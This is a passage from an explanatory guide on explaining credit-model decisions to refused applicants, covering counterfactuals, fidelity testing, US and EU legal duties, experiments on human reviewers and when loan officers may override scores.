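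The second applicant's log-odds are −1.815, and at the break-even PD of 10.7% they would be −2.120. The lender would approve the loan if they fell by 0.305. Changing one factor at a time gives these results:

- Utilisation would have to fall by just over 15 points, from 80% to 64% in whole numbers.
- One fewer inquiry would lower the log-odds by 0.300, leaving the PD at 10.76% when the exact break-even point is 10.71%. The applicant would need two fewer.
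- The credit history would have to be just over six years longer.

One fewer inquiry together with a utilisation of 79% would also be enough. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender weighs an inquiry against a percentage point of utilisation, and the model doesn't determine that weighting. The lender should also rule out changes the applicant can't make. An applicant can't undo an inquiry, and waiting six years is little help to someone who needs a loan now.

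A counterfactual shows that this version of the model would have given a different decision if only the stated inputs had been different. It doesn't guarantee a different decision later, because by the time the applicant has paid down the card, the lender may have lowered its PD cut-off or rebuilt the model. A lower PD also doesn't prove that the applicant has become a safer borrower, since the applicant may just have moved the debt elsewhere.

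### Test the explanation

A lender should test its explanations on a few hundred past refusals before putting them into letters, and again whenever the model changes.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A lender can test it by changing the factor named in the letter to the comparison group's average and running the real model. With one inquiry instead of three, the second applicant's probability of default drops to 8.2%, and with a utilisation of 60% it drops to 9.8%. With eight years of history it is still 11.8%, so a letter that mentioned only history would be misleading. Checking that Shapley values add up to the right total is a much weaker test, because they do so by construction.

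Fidelity is a bigger worry if the lender explains an opaque model by fitting a simple one to imitate it. The imitation might agree with the real model on 950 of 1,000 applications, with all 50 disagreements being people the real model refused and the imitation would have approved. If the real model refused 400 people in total, one refusal letter in eight would give reasons from a model that would have granted the loan.

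Stability means that the reasons don't change without cause. If the software samples the possible orders, the lender can run it ten times on the same application and see whether the main reason changes. Two factors with contributions of 0.31 and 0.29 will often swap places if the sampling error is 0.05. Fixing the random numbers in advance hides the swaps but doesn't make the ranking more accurate. The lender can also change an input slightly, say from 80% to 79%, but a different result isn't always a fault. Tree models split borrowers at exact thresholds, so the PD may really jump there, and a faithful explanation has to change too.

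Two methods can disagree even when both are correct. For the second applicant, the comparison with all applicants makes inquiries the main reason, yet one fewer inquiry wouldn't reverse the decision, because a factor's share of the difference isn't the same as the change needed for approval. Disagreement is still a good reason for an analyst to look at the case. Agreement is only weak evidence that the explanation is right, since both methods may share a badly chosen comparison group.

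None of these tests can show that the PD is right. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who found mathematical reasons why people can't use the most popular explanation methods to learn whether the decision about them was wrong. This is to be expected, since these methods use the model's predictions without checking them against what borrowers later did. If a model overstates the risk of a whole group, its Shapley values will still add up exactly to the wrong PD. Researchers have separately run experiments to test whether explanations help a reviewer notice such errors.

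### Decide whether the model needs to be opaque

Some researchers think lenders should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model for every applicant would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong or incomplete for some applicants. She also argued that people overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by switching to interpretable models.

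Recent comparisons give mixed support to the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate and that this harms good applicants. In Alcarva's data, the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.058 in AUC. Tree-based models had a smaller lead in the delayed-outcome tests by Liashkov and colleagues, and almost none when Baesens and colleagues used only 750 loans.

A small lender therefore seems to give up very little by choosing logistic regression. A large one may give up more, but 0.058 probably overstates the loss from using an interpretable model. Alcarva compared the neural network with one of the simplest interpretable models, and a lender could make that model more flexible, for example by giving each factor its own curve, and still be able to read it.

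It makes sense to start with the interpretable model and switch to the opaque one only if, on the lender's own later loans, the profit from the extra applicants it approves covers the cost of the additional work on explanations.

Rudin's argument is strongest on fidelity, because the lender can read the reasons from the model that made the decision. But using an interpretable model still requires judgement. The three-factor model above is about as readable as a model can be, and the main reason for its decision still depended on the comparison group.

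### What a US refusal letter must contain

Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

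The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of one that applicants may find puzzling. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short. The second applicant's letter could therefore list "number of recent inquiries" without saying how many would have been acceptable.

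Lenders that use a credit bureau's score often receive a list of the key factors that lowered it. If a lender used the score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to pass these factors on to the applicant. Doing so doesn't satisfy ECOA, because the factors explain the score, and the lender may have refused the loan for a different reason.

The rules also cover decisions made by people. If an application passes the scorecard but an officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. For the applicant whose factory was about to close, the letter must cite the concern about employment, even if the software has produced reason codes about card balances. If the score falls in a band that the lender sends to staff and an officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. If a policy rule rejects the application,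 for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that specific factor.

### The CFPB's circulars are withdrawn, but the duty remains

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the 2022 circular treated opaque algorithms as impermissible if they prevent a lender from accurately identifying its specific reasons. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. For example, a lender whose model penalises frequent cash withdrawals can't tick a box about income just because it is the closest option.

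Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, argued that the second circular contradicted existing law and created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. The circular is in some tension with the commentary, which accepts reasons as brief as "length of residence". But the commentary already required accurate reasons based on the factors actually scored, so a lender that chose the wrong reason from a checklist was already violating it before 2023.

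The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted guidance only where it reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It also said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC (2025) points out that the CFPB didn't criticise any particular circular's reading of the law in the notice, and that the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act, and courts can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive.

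The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but it doesn't list the duty to give reasons among them.

National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, again requiring lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. This may be a mistake for Circular 2022-03, which had the same subject, so a lender should check with the CFPB before citing Circular 2026-03. Either way, the duty comes from ECOA. In a submission to House Democrats in August 2026, NCLC (2026) argued that lenders must give accurate reasons whether they use an algorithm or a conventional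 method.

Colorado will soon require more from banks. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January they must disclose their use of AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Showing the data could help the applicant with the paid-off card more than a reason code would, because "85%" is easier to dispute than "card balance".

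### The call for a guaranteed explanation

Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants Congress and regulators to go further than ECOA. In its own submission to House Democrats in August, it proposed an "enforceable explainability floor" (Better Markets, 2026). Before using an AI system in credit decisions, a lender would have to demonstrate that the system could produce specific, accurate and individual reasons. Lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. According to the group, CFPB examiners had already found banks that used AI scoring models to refuse loans and couldn't explain the reasons as the law requires.

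In November, Better Markets published a report calling for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) covers the report and the group's criticism of new AI guidance from the OCC. The group objects that the guidance lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. The article relies on Better Markets' own material and includes no reply from the OCC or the banks.

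Much of the guarantee is already law, since ECOA covers refusals by any method. The important change would be to test the reasons before the lender uses the model. At present, an applicant who gets a false reason has to discover that it is false, which is nearly impossible without access to the model. An earlier test would give that work to the lender, the only party able to do it. The wording of the test would matter a great deal, because a lender could easily show that it can generate specific, individual reasons by using software that produces Shapley values for almost any model. To show that the reasons are accurate, the lender would need something like the fidelity test above, with a fixed comparison group.

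### What the EU's top court requires

EU law requires more explanation than a list of factors. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation didn't match the decision.

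The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex the model, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had taken a different approach. The expert thought the woman who was scored should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The judges linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

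They also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual, an account of how far different data would have changed the result. Sending only a counterfactual would be risky, because the judgment requires the applicant to be able to understand which data the lender used. "You would have been approved at a utilisation of 64%" leaves out the second applicant's inquiries and length of credit history.

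Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. A company can still make that argument, but it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally ruled out access to trade secrets, but national law can't do so in every case.

The GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act all provide for an explanation. Under Article 86, it covers the role of a high-risk system in the decision and the decision's main elements. UK courts don't have to follow the CJEU's 2025 ruling. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) argue in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* that Parliament should create a statutory right to an explanation, and report new evidence that the public wants one for refused credit applications.

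For the second applicant, a German lender could write that its model estimated a 14% chance of default within 12 months, above its limit of 10.7%. The letter could say that the model used a credit utilisation of 80%, three recent inquiries and four years of credit history, and that the utilisation and inquiries raised the estimate most compared with other applicants. It could add that the lender would have approved the loan if utilisation had been 64% and everything else unchanged. The letter should also give the date of the bureau's figures and explain how to correct them.

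## Check that the explanation helps a person find errors

An explanation can match the model exactly and still leave a reviewer unable to tell that a decision is wrong. The lender can run the fidelity test with only a computer, but has to watch people use the explanation to find out whether it helps them catch mistakes.

A reviewer might catch either wrong input data or faulty decision logic. For the applicant whose card balance was out of date, the reviewer compares a figure in the file with a document, which takes care but no opinion about credit risk. Faulty logic produces a bad result from correct figures. Suppose an applicant approaches three lenders in one week to find the cheapest loan, and the model counts the three inquiries as three signs of financial trouble. No document would reveal this error, so the reviewer has to know why people make inquiries and decide that these deserve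 less weight.

An explanation that gives recent credit inquiries as the main reason would accurately describe the model's decision here. It might lead the reviewer to question that reason, or it might just make the refusal seem justified.

### An experiment with 8,860 consumers

In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each the same five credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision on each one, and earned money for correct answers. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes.

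The algorithm was a small decision tree built on real credit file data. It correctly accepted one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were wrong:

- The algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The tree looked only at debt collection accounts, and ignored an income of £180,000 and a card balance at 11% of the limit.
- The tree failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

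Each participant saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The first, a data list, gave all six facts available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second, a set of ranked factors, gave only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application. The third added sources and averages to the ranked factors, and the fourth also gave the exact rule the tree had applied.

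| Share who judged correctly | Data list | Ranked factors | Factors with sources and averages | The same plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

The data list made the input error slightly harder to spot, perhaps because there was more to read, but it made flawed logic much easier to spot. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people who can see how an algorithm decides start checking whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether that logic is sound. The best support for this is that adding the exact rule, the only difference between the last two versions, cut detection of the overweighted fact by 12 percentage points.

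The advantage of the data list over the ranked factors is harder to interpret because the ranked version both left out the unused facts and added importance ratings, and either change could have made it less helpful. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages, and only the data list came with a warning that the algorithm doesn't always consider everything shown. That warning nearly reveals the answer for the applicant with the £280,000 income.

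A participant could also have got four of the five decisions right (80%) without reading anything, by accepting the one approval and challenging every refusal. Only the data-list group averaged higher. Challenging every refusal worked far better here than it normally would at a lender, because three of the four refusals in the experiment were wrong.

Participants couldn't tell which explanation helped them most. In the data-list group, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, which did worse overall. A lender that asks its reviewers which screen they prefer could easily choose one that helps them less.

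The participants were consumers, not loan officers. An officer has seen hundreds of files and may know from experience how much a high income offsets a recent debt collection. The officer may also be more tired, more rushed and less sympathetic than someone imagining their own application. None of the errors was a wrongful approval, which is the expensive kind for a lender. The experiment is still a good reason for a lender to test whether its explanations help people find flawed logic as well as wrong data, but the percentages will probably differ for its own staff.

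### Loan officers who disagreed at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators assessed real applications. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's rationale. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the evaluators first made a decision alone, then made a final one after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

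In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Showing the rationale increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information, but reduced it when they had little. One plausible reason is that a rationale is only useful to a reviewer who has other facts to check it against, and a thin file contains few.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective but didn't make evaluators disagree much more often. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 500 files and officers override it 40 times, a rate of 8%. If 15 of those overrides fix an error and 25 spoil a correct decision, the lender ends up with 60 wrong decisions, 10 more than if officers had left the model alone. If 30 fix an error and 10 spoil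 a correct decision, it ends up with 30.

Evaluators were better at judging when to disagree with the algorithm if its explanation contradicted itself, meaning that the factors it highlighted didn't fit together or didn't fit the case. For example, an explanation might give a steady income and no missed payments as the main factors in a refusal. Evaluators who merely reached decisions differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this didn't improve the result, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

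Lu reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of people who went on to default. The interview gives the direction of these effects and not their size, so a lender can't use it to forecast how many good borrowers it would gain. A related experiment by Lu and Zhang on microloans in China does have figures. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports a default rate of 3.1% when officers had about 70 facts per applicant and an explanation, against 5.2% for the AI alone. (A default rate can also fall because officers approve fewer people.)

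It may also help to tell reviewers which facts the model has already used. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on forecasting demand. People tended to take a fixed average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked.

A loan officer with this habit would refuse some good loans and approve some bad ones. Suppose the officer always averages the model's estimate with their own. The model gives the applicant with the paid-off card a PD of 14%, and the officer, who has read the bank statement, puts it at 9%. The average is 11.5%, above the cut-off of 10.7%, so the officer refuses a good loan. The model also gives another applicant a PD of 14%. The officer knows nothing extra about this applicant but has a good feeling and guesses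 6%. The average is 10%, below the cut-off, so the officer approves a bad loan.

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, listing the algorithm's inputs reduced this habit, because people could see when their own information was new. The FCA result seems to conflict with this, since participants who saw only the facts the algorithm had used were worse at noticing what it had left out, but the tasks were different. Knowing that the model didn't use the bank statement helps an officer who has one more than it helps someone who has to work out unaided whether an omission matters.

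### Better probabilities and friendlier explanations

Two laboratory studies from 2025 tried to improve what people see. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make more use of a model when its probabilities are accurate. They had 175 online workers each play loan officer on 20 past loans. For each loan, participants rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the model's predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating. They received small bonuses and penalties that depended on whether the borrower had repaid.

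Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, but participants' ratings followed the calibrated predictions no more closely than the uncalibrated ones, and they didn't report trusting either version more. A lender still needs calibration for its cut-off, but it shouldn't expect reviewers to notice the improvement.

The ratings followed the predictions more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the displayed numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. They used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people treat very likely events as less certain than they are. On the curve in the paper, people perceive a displayed 95% as about 86%, so the system has to display 95% or more to convey an 86% chance of repayment.

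A lender should not copy this. An 86% chance of repayment is a PD of 14%, but displaying it as 95% implies a PD of 5%. An officer who compared that 5% with the cut-off of 10.7% would approve the loan. The study also measured how closely people followed the model, not how well they caught its mistakes, and following the model more closely makes the decision worse when the model is wrong.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured mistakes more directly. (XAI means explainable AI.) In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations such as Shapley values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

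| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

(The other scripted chatbot, which steered people back to the factors they had relied on in their first decision, did about as well as the one in the table.)

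Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw them corrected more of their own mistakes but also abandoned more of their own correct answers, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Every group would have done better by always following the AI. The GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long as the control group and abandoned the most correct answers, significantly more than the dashboard group. It also had a poorer understanding of which factors affected the model's output.

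With about three wrong recommendations in ten loans, each person's score for keeping a correct answer is based on very few cases. The participants were mostly people with no background in machine learning, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model might explain the advice more accurately, but it would probably also be more persuasive, so a lender has no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

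### Case files drafted by a language model

Lenders can also use a language model to draft the file that the reviewer reads. The draft might combine the PD, the main reasons, the relevant lending policy and some portfolio figures. This saves time, but it gives the reviewer a new source of error to watch for. For example, the draft for the applicant with the paid-off card might read "card use of 85%, consistent with financial strain" and leave out the bank statement, the one document that would change the decision. The reviewer might not notice the omission, because the figure matches the bureau's file and the sentence sounds sensible.

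*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that assembles such files. The prototype keeps the model's results, the policy text and the database figures separate, so that nobody mistakes a generated sentence for a prediction or a rule. A reviewer makes the final decision.

Tiwari tested each part separately. The policy search put the right section first for 26 of 28 questions, the database tool answered all six test queries correctly, and the software sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component. The probability-of-default (PD) model, trained on LendingClub loans, had an AUC of 0.711 on loans from 2018. At the chosen threshold, about 74% of the people it flagged as likely defaulters had repaid, so a reviewer would have many errors to correct.

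The paper also reports that the ranking of factors was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, but stable explanations aren't necessarily useful. The most important factor was the loan's interest rate, which already reflects LendingClub's view of the risk. A reviewer who reads that a high interest rate counts against the applicant could easily mistake the lender's earlier opinion for independent evidence.

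Tiwari checked the complete case file for only one applicant, to confirm that all the parts were present and valid. That applicant had a 61% probability of default, so the case wasn't borderline. Human review is part of CredWise's design, but the tests cover only the software. None of the paper's seven research questions involves giving reviewers the files to see whether they make better decisions or notice when a draft is wrong.

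Applicants use language models too, and Lu's page describes an experiment on how this affects reviewers. Fifty-nine professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model's help. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more good borrowers with no change in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. A lender's own drafts might have the same effect if they all sound alike.

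### Plant known errors in review files

A lender can test its own reviewers by planting known errors in review files and counting how many they catch. This test is useful because studies of consumers and online workers can't show how the lender's staff will behave. Since the lender planted the errors, it knows which decisions are wrong without waiting to see who repays, which avoids the selective labels problem.

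1. Copy closed applications, disguise the applicants' identities and check that the data and the decision are sound. Leave most of the copies unchanged. Never alter a live application.
2. Plant input errors in some of them. For example, raise the card use that the model receives from 17% to 85%, and leave the card statement that shows 17% in the file.
3. Plant logic errors in others by running an altered copy of the model. In the earlier three-factor model, doubling the weight on inquiries raises the PD of someone with three inquiries from 6% to 13.6%. Have two senior officers agree on the right decision beforehand, since it is partly a matter of judgement.
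4. Use errors that change the decision, and include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.
5. Produce the PD and the explanation from the altered data or the altered model. If the explanation still comes from the original, reviewers may notice the mismatch and not the error.
6. Assign versions of the explanation at random, including one that shows only the PD. If a language model drafts the files, test its drafts against the original documents in the same way.

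The altered files should be a small share of the work, perhaps one in ten, because reviewers who expect constant errors will check more carefully than usual. Staff should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are altered. The lender also needs to make sure that the test files don't trigger letters or loan payments.

For each file, the lender should record

- the reviewer's decision before and after seeing the model's result, which shows how often people abandon a correct answer
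- the error the reviewer named, since someone who overturns a refusal out of sympathy hasn't found anything
- any correct decision the reviewer overturned
- the time spent and the documents opened
- the reviewer's confidence, to compare with the results.

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 test files with each of two explanations, and the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Data list with documents | Ranked factors |
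|---|---|---|
| Input errors caught, out of 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Logic errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Correct decisions overturned, out of 900 | 18 | 9 |

Which explanation is better depends on the errors in the lender's real files. If 1,000 real files contain 80 input errors and 20 logic errors, reviewers would leave or create about 50 wrong decisions with the data list and 31 with the ranked factors. With 20 input errors and 80 logic errors, they would leave or create about 56 with the data list and 67 with the ranked factors. The earlier checks on data and outcomes give a lender some idea of which type of error is more common in its files.

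With 50 planted errors of each kind, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A few careless reviewers can also distort the totals, so each reviewer should see both explanations, each on different files. The lender should count wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals, which cost it much less.

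## Decide which cases a person may override

When a reviewer finds a wrong card balance, the lender can usually correct it and run the model again. An override is for cases where the lender can't do that, or where the inputs are right and the reviewer still thinks the PD is wrong. It improves the decision only if the reviewer knows something that helps predict repayment and that the model hasn't used.

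General knowledge can count too, such as knowing that three inquiries in one week usually mean an applicant was comparing prices.

### How strong the new information has to be

In the running example, say the lender's system accepts card balances only from the bureau, so the officer who has read the bank statement can't change the 14%. Reviewing the file costs 40 in staff time. Approving the loan covers that cost only if

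600 − 5,600p ≥ 40

which means a true PD of 10% or less.

Odds make it easier to work out what evidence would lower the PD from 14% to 10%. A PD of 14% is odds of 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163, and a PD of 10% is odds of 0.111. By Bayes' rule, the officer multiplies the old odds by the ratio of how common the new fact is among people who default to how common it is among people who repay. That ratio has to be 0.111 / 0.163 = 0.68 or lower.

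Suppose 15% of borrowers who repay could produce a statement like this one. If 9% of those who default could also produce one, the ratio is 0.6 and the PD falls to 8.9%. If 12% of defaulters could, the ratio is 0.8, the PD is 11.5%, and the officer should let the refusal stand.

The comparison must be among applicants with the same PD. In the whole population, three months' savings might be half as common among defaulters as among repayers. That ratio of 0.5 would lower the applicant's PD from 14% to 7.5%. But people with savings also miss fewer payments and carry lower card balances, and the model already includes both. Among applicants with a PD of 14%, 24% of defaulters and 30% of repayers might have the savings. The ratio would then be 0.8 and the PD would again be 11.5%. An officer who used the first ratio would approve a loan with an expected loss of about 45.

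The further the probability of default is from the cut-off, the stronger the evidence for an override has to be. For refusals, the new fact must be more common among defaulters than among non-defaulters, so the ratio of the two rates is above 1.

| Model's PD | Override | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Refuse | at least 6.3 |
| 6% | Refuse | at least 2.0 |
| 8% | Refuse | at least 1.5 |
| 12% | Approve | at most 0.81 |
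| 14% | Approve | at most 0.68 |
| 20% | Approve | at most 0.44 |
| 30% | Approve | at most 0.26 |

Hardly any lender knows these ratios exactly, but a rough guess is enough to rule out a lot of weak evidence. For example, a payslip that only confirms the income on the form has a ratio close to 1, because nearly every employed applicant can produce one, whether or not they later default.

The 10% limit is for deciding whether a review is worth its cost of 40. Once the officer has read the file, that money is spent, and any PD below the break-even point of 10.7% justifies approval. But most reviews end in refusal again. If only one in five leads to an approval, each approval has to cover the cost of five reviews, or 200, so the approved applicants need an average PD of 7.1% or less.

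### Grounds a lender should accept

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), examination guidance that the agency withdrew in April 2026, sorted overrides into three kinds, and this classification is still useful. Policy overrides follow rules that management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides use facts that are missing from the model's data or too rare there for the model to learn from. Intuitive overrides are based on what the guidance called "gut feeling".

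Only the informational kind clearly meets the condition above. A lender could accept these grounds:

- A proven data error that the lender can't correct in time, such as another person's debt in the applicant's bureau file.
- A changed circumstance with documents, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job or, for a refusal, a layoff notice.
- A case unlike the reference data, such as a recent immigrant with ten years of good credit history abroad.

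In the last of these cases, the model's training data included no one like this applicant. That is a reason to distrust the 14%, but not to think the true figure is lower. The officer still needs evidence, here the foreign credit report, before approving the loan.

An officer should not override the model on a general impression. "Seems reliable" might contain real information, but nobody can check it or apply it consistently to the next applicant. A fact the model has already scored isn't a ground for an override either. If the scorecard gave 55 points for no missed payments, an officer who approves the loan because of the clean payment record counts that record twice.

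Collateral, which the OCC listed as an example of additional information, may not change the applicant's PD, but it reduces what the lender loses on default. If the applicant offers collateral that cuts this loss from 5,000 to 2,000, the break-even PD rises to 600 / 2,600, or 23%, and the loan at 14% has an expected profit of 236. The officer should record this as a change in the loan's terms, since the model's PD may have been right. In the EU, a lender that takes collateral must still conclude that the borrower is likely to repay.

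Policy overrides don't require a person's judgement. If management wants to approve everyone who has banked with the lender for ten years and has a PD below 13%, it can write that rule into the system and test it on past loans. It can do the same with a good reason that officers give repeatedly. The OCC wanted banks to monitor overrides partly to find out whether their models were missing important factors. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) also treats frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system doesn't fit the lender's policies.

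### Separate rules for approvals and refusals

A lender that decides purely by score can answer a complaint of unequal treatment by saying that the approved applicant scored higher. The OCC accepted this answer in its 1997 guidance, but warned that it may fail once staff can override the score. The refused applicant can then point to someone with a similar score whom an officer approved.

US examiners test the two kinds of override separately, using a method in the FDIC's *Fair Lending*, an appendix to the August 2025 edition of its consumer compliance manual. To test low-side overrides on a scorecard with a cut-off of 110, the examiner finds the lowest score that an officer approved, say 95, and looks at refused applicants from a protected group who scored 95 or more. If the officer approved the applicant who scored 95 because of large savings, and a refused applicant had similar savings,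 the lender has to explain the difference.

For high-side overrides, the examiner starts with the protected group. If a woman scored 130 and an officer refused her because she had just changed jobs, the examiner looks for men who scored 130 or less, had also just changed jobs and got the loan.

A low-side override therefore creates a duty to offer the same exception to others. A lender can't meet that duty if only customers who know their branch manager hear that exceptions exist. For a high-side override, the applicant should have a chance to answer the officer's reason for refusing, because the applicant whose factory is closing, for example, may already have another job.

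The grounds for refusal should also be narrower, because when an officer wrongly refuses an applicant, there is no loan to show the mistake. A lender could allow officers to refuse only on documented facts or suspected fraud, while letting them consider a wider range of evidence in an applicant's favour. Officers would then sometimes have to make loans they have doubts about.

### Choose which files a person reads

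No lender can afford to have officers search every file for new information, so lenders usually review only applicants in a band around the cut-off. The band's width should depend on how much officers can learn from a file. Suppose a review always reveals that the applicant is either six percentage points safer or six points riskier than the model estimated, and that both are equally likely. Applicants estimated at 12% then turn out to be at 6% or 18%. The lender approves the safer half at an expected profit of 264 each, so the average gain per review is 132, or 92 after subtracting the review's cost of 40. Applicants estimated at 20% turn out to be at 14% or 26%, and the lender refuses them all, so the 40 spent on each review is wasted.

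Repeating this calculation for every PD shows that files with a PD between 6.1% and 15.3% are worth reading. If reviews moved the PD by only three points in either direction, the band would shrink to between 9.1% and 12.3%. If they moved it by only one point, no file would be worth reading, because even at the cut-off the gain would be smaller than the cost.

Some banks sent everyone in a band of scores, from 190 to 210, to an analyst and didn't count those decisions as overrides. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended counting overrides from the top of the band, so that approving someone with 200 points was a low-side override. Otherwise a bank could widen its band until officers decided a third of all applications and still report almost no overrides.

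A review is worth more on a larger loan. If the loan is 100,000 and all the profits and losses are ten times larger, the band in the six-point example widens to between 4.9% and 16.6%. On a loan of 1,000, a review could gain at most about 17 and would cost 40, so it would never pay for itself. This is a good commercial reason to automate decisions on small loans, but the applicant still has a legal right to a review.

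Applicants who ask for a review often have information the model lacks. The applicant with the paid-off card knew about the payment weeks before any lender could. Waiting for requests is an efficient way to find new information, but it favours people who know they can ask and have the time and confidence to do so. FDIC examiners check whether a bank handles requests to reconsider a refusal consistently across groups. Consistent handling doesn't help people who never ask, so the lender should also count how many requests come from each group.

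Many people may want a human to make the decision. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 US adults, each about one of four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In three of the four, participants significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one, often because a person could consider context and things that are hard to quantify. This preference isn't evidence that people decide better, and the mortgage question was about setting a high or low interest rate rather than approving a loan.

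In the San Francisco Fed's collection, Chris Aldridge, community affairs director at the US lender Fifth Third Bank, describes a committee that met weekly to review every mortgage refusal to a minority applicant. Aldridge reports that the bank refused African American applicants 25% less often than lenders in its home market did overall, but the bank also had lending targets and outreach programmes, so the effect of the reviews is unknown. A lender considering such a rule should get legal advice first, because it gives some applicants a second chance on the basis of race.

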